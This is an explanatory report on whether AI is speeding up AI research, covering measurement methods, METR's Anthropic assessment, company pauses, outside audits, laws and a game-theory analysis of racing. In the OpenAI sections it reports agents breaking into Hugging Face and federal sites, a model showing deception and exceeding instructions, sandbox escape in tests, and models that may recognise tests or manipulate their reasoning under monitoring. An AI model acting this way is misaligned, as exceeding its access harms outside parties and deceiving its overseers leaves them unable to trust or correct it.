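Anthropic's acceleration test depends on how much faster AI progress has become and how much of that change AI caused, and nobody can observe either directly. More capable models speed up researchers, faster researchers find more algorithmic improvements, and those improvements make the next model more capable. Benchmarks and time horizons measure the start of this chain, staff surveys and counts of code measure the middle, and the trend of a capability index measures the end. A company can measure any one of these parts accurately and still misjudge whether it has crossed the threshold.

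### Benchmarks and time horizons

A developer can give a model research tasks that people have already done and compare the results, but the comparison stops being informative once the model passes nearly all of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Benchmark tasks also come with a clear goal and a scoring method, which researchers usually have to work out for themselves.

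METR's time horizon puts models of very different ability on a single scale, human working time. The method, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with skilled people doing a set of tasks while METR records how long each one takes. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone, and the model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

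METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". At one doubling every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months.

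The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts at each task and estimates the time where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Critics of OpenAI's framework wanted development to stop at a horizon of two months. An error by a factor of 2.3 would change when a model reached that horizon by about five months in either direction.

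### Staff surveys and controlled trials

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In a survey Anthropic published, staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the questions of what staff were asked and how long they spent answering. Without the wording, "four times as productive" could mean that a task takes a quarter of the time, or that the company gets as much done as it would with four times the staff. These claims are quite different, because a team of 40 rarely works four times as fast as a team of ten.

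People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's trial of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have better tools and far more practice with them, so their error is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

Even accurate estimates of speed can overstate value. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey, because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, an agent might draw 20 charts in an hour that would have taken a researcher a week by hand, but the researcher would never have spent a week on them.

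A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, but it needs people who will work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, begun in August 2025, in which many developers refused to do so. Their refusal probably made the measured benefit too small, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task took.

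### Counting lines of code

Code output can be measured without relying on impressions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much of an overstatement it was. Suppose that code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and designing experiments, matter equally:

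research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because researchers would then spend more or less of their time on code.

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024. Models write longer code for the same function, and people now ask for scripts they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5 for researchers, but Nate Rush, a colleague, suggested discounting AI code more heavily. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and only half of it matters, the real increase in code is 2.7-fold and the speed-up is 1.6.

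When researchers work faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays the same, software progress is 1.8 times as fast when researchers work 2.8 times as fast, and 1.3 times as fast when they work 1.6 times as fast. Both results come from the same eightfold increase in code. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

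### The trend of a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress directly. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It can therefore place models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, and harder benchmarks can replace saturated ones. Anthropic's version, AECI, adds many internal benchmarks.

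Saturation is still a problem if too few hard benchmarks remain. In a simple version of such an index, a model's ability relative to a benchmark's difficulty is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its share of correct answers. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the estimated ability, but going from 97% to 99% adds 1.12, or 14 times as much. When scores are near 100%, a few mistakes in the answer key can therefore shift the estimate as much as months of progress would.

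An index also doesn't show what caused a change. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd uses revenue to show another way totals can mislead. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of total revenue grew, the industry's growth rate rose, which could happen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

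### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to combine these measures is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also saw staff surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

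METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this is mostly the trend in AECI:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
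| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

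METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

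Most of the reasons for these judgements are secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders might therefore not find the evidence conclusive even if they could see it.

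Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

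News reports left out some of the qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's figures cover benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how those scores relate to wider usefulness.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most serious challenge to METR's account, made in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that the trend break may have a different cause. OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled with the arrival of reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has thus had a single doubling, and Anthropic's may be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later.

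If so, people could achieve the doubled pace without much help from AI, and Anthropic would need to double it again to meet its own test. METR's judgement that AI is causing the *current* acceleration contradicts this, but the evidence for that judgement is redacted.

Part of the change may also have been a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a step up with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the data well. Whether there was a jump affects forecasts, because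 a jump wouldn't recur each year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used to run experiments. A company has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute when its researchers suddenly produce more ideas. Tadepalli calculates that counting it lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. As a rough check with Greenblatt's model, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. It is debatable whether the extra compute should be counted separately, since on this account Anthropic buys it because AI has made its researchers faster.

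### The argument over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at very low. METR reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the staff survey behind the conclusion for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and for counting one missing response as a negative one. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

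By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

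The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these measurements, yet Anthropic's rule requiring outside reviews applies only once the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

METR's review of the August section appeared alongside its November assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning, and a company can reach it well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

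In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

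The public numbers don't establish whether the threshold has been crossed. If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The right baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, but METR's baseline runs until October 2025, when Claude was already writing a good deal of code. A baseline without that help might have been slower, which would make the true ratio higher. But METR also warns that the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make the true ratio lower. A company that must show it is below a threshold couldn't do so with this evidence, while one that must act only after it is shown to be above the threshold could still wait. Anthropic's test also applies if the company expects a doubling, which makes waiting harder to defend.

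Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon reports that the model has not reached the company's levels for machine-learning research. But the acceleration level refers to AI having "substantially" accelerated progress and gives no number. The laboratory's chief could therefore call recursive self-improvement a major factor in its progress that same autumn without contradicting the card. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it does not check Google's claim.

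### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra also worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first assumption is that all the extra progress comes from better algorithms, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of all progress, as in Anthropic's 9-fold example, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it.

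Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. The pace of algorithmic progress then depends on the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the figure from the previous step, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour gives somewhat lower numbers:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed if its weight is 0.5 | Labour needed if its weight is 0.55 |
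| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |

Finally, Cotra assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Steady growth in staff and computing power used to compensate for this. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the number of people still grows at its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast.

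"Ten times as fast" here means that a researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including thinking and reading. This is a much larger gain than having ten times as many researchers would bring, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. That is close to tenfold, but self-reports of this kind have been unreliable before, so they add little confidence.

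Kwa's much lower figures conflict with Cotra's less than they appear to. Kwa's calculation from July used code output from the spring, counted no benefit outside coding, and estimated what it would take to double the pace of *software* research, which would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress raises the overall pace to only 1.5 times what it was. Most of the remaining gap comes from Cotra's last two steps and from half a year of model improvements.

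The middle step is the easiest to challenge. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments, and if the company now has twice as much as the old trend would have given it, researchers would have to be 4.5 times as fast, instead of 9, to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. To double the pace, they would have to be only twice as fast.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. That would require better models to add research labour, the added labour to produce more progress even when computing power doesn't keep up, and that progress to yield still better models. A doubling without any sign of a compute shortage counts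 against economists who expected one immediately. A shortage could still appear later, particularly if the most valuable algorithms only work at larger training scales. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the assessment, put it at 1.5 or more.

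### Why measurement is getting harder

In METR's 20 November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They extend the time-horizon tasks to much longer and more open-ended work, which requires longer human trials. If METR had three people attempt each of 30 month-long tasks, it would need seven and a half years of skilled labour, and the models might pass most of the tasks before the results were ready.

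Open-ended tasks pose a different problem because no program can score them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new tests, was unsurprised by the results and said much more work was needed.

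These failures matter for the threshold because almost every other measurement comes from work that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning has improved models most. The index could rise rapidly while models still can't choose a good research question. If Anthropic is right that progress comes mostly from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, the pace could double anyway. But if choosing the question is the harder part, scores on well-specified tasks will overstate how close AI is to replacing the researchers who choose it. Graders will then have to compare the models' research choices with the researchers' and wait months to learn which were better.

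## Deciding what happens once a threshold is near or crossed

A company can act before anyone establishes whether its research has doubled in pace. It can add safeguards, slow down, stop part of the work or let outsiders examine the work, and governments can impose limits. Each of these happened to some extent in 2026, mostly because AI agents had broken into computer systems rather than because they had automated research.

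| Response | Example from 2026 | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More safeguards | OpenAI added an alignment test that can keep a new model out of internal use | The company |
| Slower work | OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model | The company |
| A pause | OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer and again in September | The company |
| Outside audit | METR studied Anthropic's research, and OpenAI let in four groups of assessors | The companies, which also agreed the terms |
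| Legal limits | California began to require reports on the risks of internal use | State legislators |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company gave two reasons. One was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less responsible ones and lose its ability to do safety research. The other was that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

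The promise had always allowed exceptions. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them, so some have lost trust in its newer commitments too.

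Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The rewrite also turned this promise into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while a report in which the company admits to a high risk and explains why it is going ahead anyway won't get the same reaction. A pause would also have been a credible warning, they say, because it would have cost Anthropic money. They add that if no company can afford to stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

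They nevertheless came to see the decision more positively. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used its escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Dropping the promise openly seemed better than either. That is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced the promise with so little. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that it could have kept on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

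### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

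Under that framework, OpenAI's leaders could make the decision without any outside body's agreement. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Because the benchmark might have leaked into Astra's training data, staff built another from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

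By then OpenAI had restarted the large run, on 28 August, after introducing stricter safety and security requirements. It had also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack by taking the hardest tasks from the test involved in that incident and placing tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

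The improvement is large, but OpenAI had built the test around an incident it already understood, and Astra may have recognised it as a test.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites that summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), agents had found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, and had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. They apparently obtained only public information. The incidents may have happened before the August safeguards were in place, so they don't prove that those safeguards failed. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run before disclosing them. It said it would resume training only when it was confident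 that it had additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company can check.

Three days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain also said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

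This is a clear example of a company holding back a finished model because of its behavior as well as its capabilities. But shelving a product doesn't necessarily keep the model out of the company's own research. The test OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra matters more here because it can block internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

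None of these decisions were based on OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached only the High level in that category, which doesn't require a pause. A company would also find it harder to accept a pause over automated research. OpenAI could limit Astra's hacking abilities and still sell the rest of the model, but a developer that stopped using AI for research would give up what was putting it ahead.

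Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent admission that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR could examine internal data at Anthropic but couldn't publish most of its best evidence. OpenAI's agreements with four groups, announced on 16 November 2026, give the assessors parts of its code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports the terms:

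| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run and can sample versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
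| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviours such as deception | Six weeks at OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This arrangement is better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's October review, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

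The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees may know about failed experiments or ignored warnings that were never written down, and these would be hard for Apollo to establish independently.

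Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more access. On 12 September, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, Altman said independent evaluators would have the same access as employees. The November terms fall short of this, and former safety researchers at OpenAI have called them unacceptable.

OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also pay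 their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, but without long-established rules on what an auditor must check.

### What the law requires for models used only inside a company

Most rules for AI products begin to apply when a company offers something to customers, so they may never apply to a model that writes training code for its own developer.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers this case most directly. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if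 it puts lives in immediate danger. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear to contain broadly the information required in the quarterly summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require a company to describe its risks and follow its own framework. Neither sets a level of automation at which research must stop, so a company whose models did nearly all its research could comply fully.

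The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Under its preamble, models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it is unclear how far this covers models that a company never releases. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, comes closest to a duty to pause. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But they also define what counts as acceptable, so the promise's strength depends largely on how closely the European Commission examines their criteria.

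New federal limits in the United States look unlikely for now. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers' efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But Condon reports that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", just after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers.

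On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the compact applied only to AI that improves itself without human direction, it could miss a company where people still approve every training run but no longer understand what they are approving.

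OpenAI has also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These would help with the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause, but only if governments could check that everyone was following them.

### Whether to continue

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, by August 2026 the biggest question in the debate over slowing AI down was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

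In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for continuing under supervision. He says that automated research is the only way for the company to remain at the frontier, and that general progress also benefits safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped make early assistants useful as well as better behaved, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor what a model writes while it thinks. His strongest argument is that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so people will need powerful and trustworthy AI to secure those systems before others attack them.

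Yet Pachocki doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate research. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Monitoring models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use, which training has to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning or doing without it. Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns until there are mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

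There is some evidence that automated research can help with safety. Claude agents reduced known faults in other models much more than proposals from experienced researchers did. Because the agents ran on existing models, the result supports using today's models for safety research, but it is weaker evidence on whether to train stronger ones to do more of it.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, writes in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) that the institute backs a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Türk wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants binding independent oversight, no liability protection for the companies, and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States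 and China.

What a limit of this kind would restrict depends on the definition of self-improvement, which is disputed. Under the broad definition, it would restrict even the automated tests and AI judges that help people catch errors, while under the strict one it would not restrict anything yet. A workable rule would probably have to name specific activities, such as letting agents start large training runs or change their own evaluators.

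The November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety makes the narrower complaint that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite Anthropic's February decision to drop the pause. They had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

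Even people who support slowing down mean different things by it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on "pacing" AI development. Ball means a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown is compatible with a lot of automated research and is very far from what Brakel wants.

Weston and Foerster argue that developers should aim for AI that collaborates with human researchers, rather than AI that fully automates research. This AI would work with people at every stage, from choosing the problem to analysing errors, and developers would create benchmarks and training data for collaboration as they once did for coding. Major advances have needed both new data and new methods, with many dead ends, and people and AI are currently good at different parts of that work. Weston and Foerster therefore expect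 collaboration to be faster and safer than full automation. Fully automated research could also pursue the wrong goal, because "solving AI" leaves out what people need.

The claim about speed is the weak point. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents working alone beat people on a problem with a clear score. Nobody has run a comparable test on finding a new kind of method, where human judgement might count for more. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. If that includes research, keeping people involved at every step will eventually slow a company down, and the company will face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

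### Whether to start when a rival may start too

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) includes a short analysis of whether to begin recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. The analysis uses game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Conitzer also argues that we don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

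An example with invented numbers shows why this is such an obstacle. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to start now or wait until the process is safe. If there is a catastrophe, both receive 0. Otherwise, the company that finishes first receives 100 and the other receives 60. If both start now or both wait, each is equally likely to finish first, so each receives 80 on average if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe is more likely if both start now, because they will rush.

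If a company thinks the risk is 25% when one starts and 35% when both do, it compares its options like this:

- If the rival waits, starting is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75, and waiting is worth 80.
- If the rival starts, starting is worth 0.65 × 80 = 52, and waiting is worth 0.75 × 60 = 45.

It should therefore do whatever it expects the rival to do. Other estimates of the risk lead to different choices:

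| Risk if one starts / both start | Start or wait if the rival waits | Start or wait if the rival starts | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 10% | 95 or 80 | 72 or 57 | Start in either case |
| 25% / 35% | 75 or 80 | 52 or 45 | Copy the rival |
| 50% / 70% | 50 or 80 | 24 or 30 | Wait in either case |

In the first row both companies start and get 72 each, although both would have got 80 by waiting. They need an enforceable agreement, because each would gain by breaking a mere promise. In the second row neither wants to start first, so trust may be enough. If q is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is better when:

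80q + 45(1 − q) > 75q + 52(1 − q)

This is true when q is above 7/12, or about 58%. Inspectors or hardware checks could raise q above that level by making each company more confident that the other is waiting. In the last row, a company should wait even if it is sure that its rival won't.

The companies may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the first row and the other believes the second, the first company, which is more optimistic, will start regardless. That will lead the second to start too, even though it thinks there is a 35% chance of catastrophe.

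The argument that rivals will do it anyway is thus much stronger in the second row than in the third. Its strength also depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. If a company values coming second at 10 instead of 60, it should start when its rival does even in the last row, because 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Companies that consider each other reckless can all use this reasoning to justify almost any risk.
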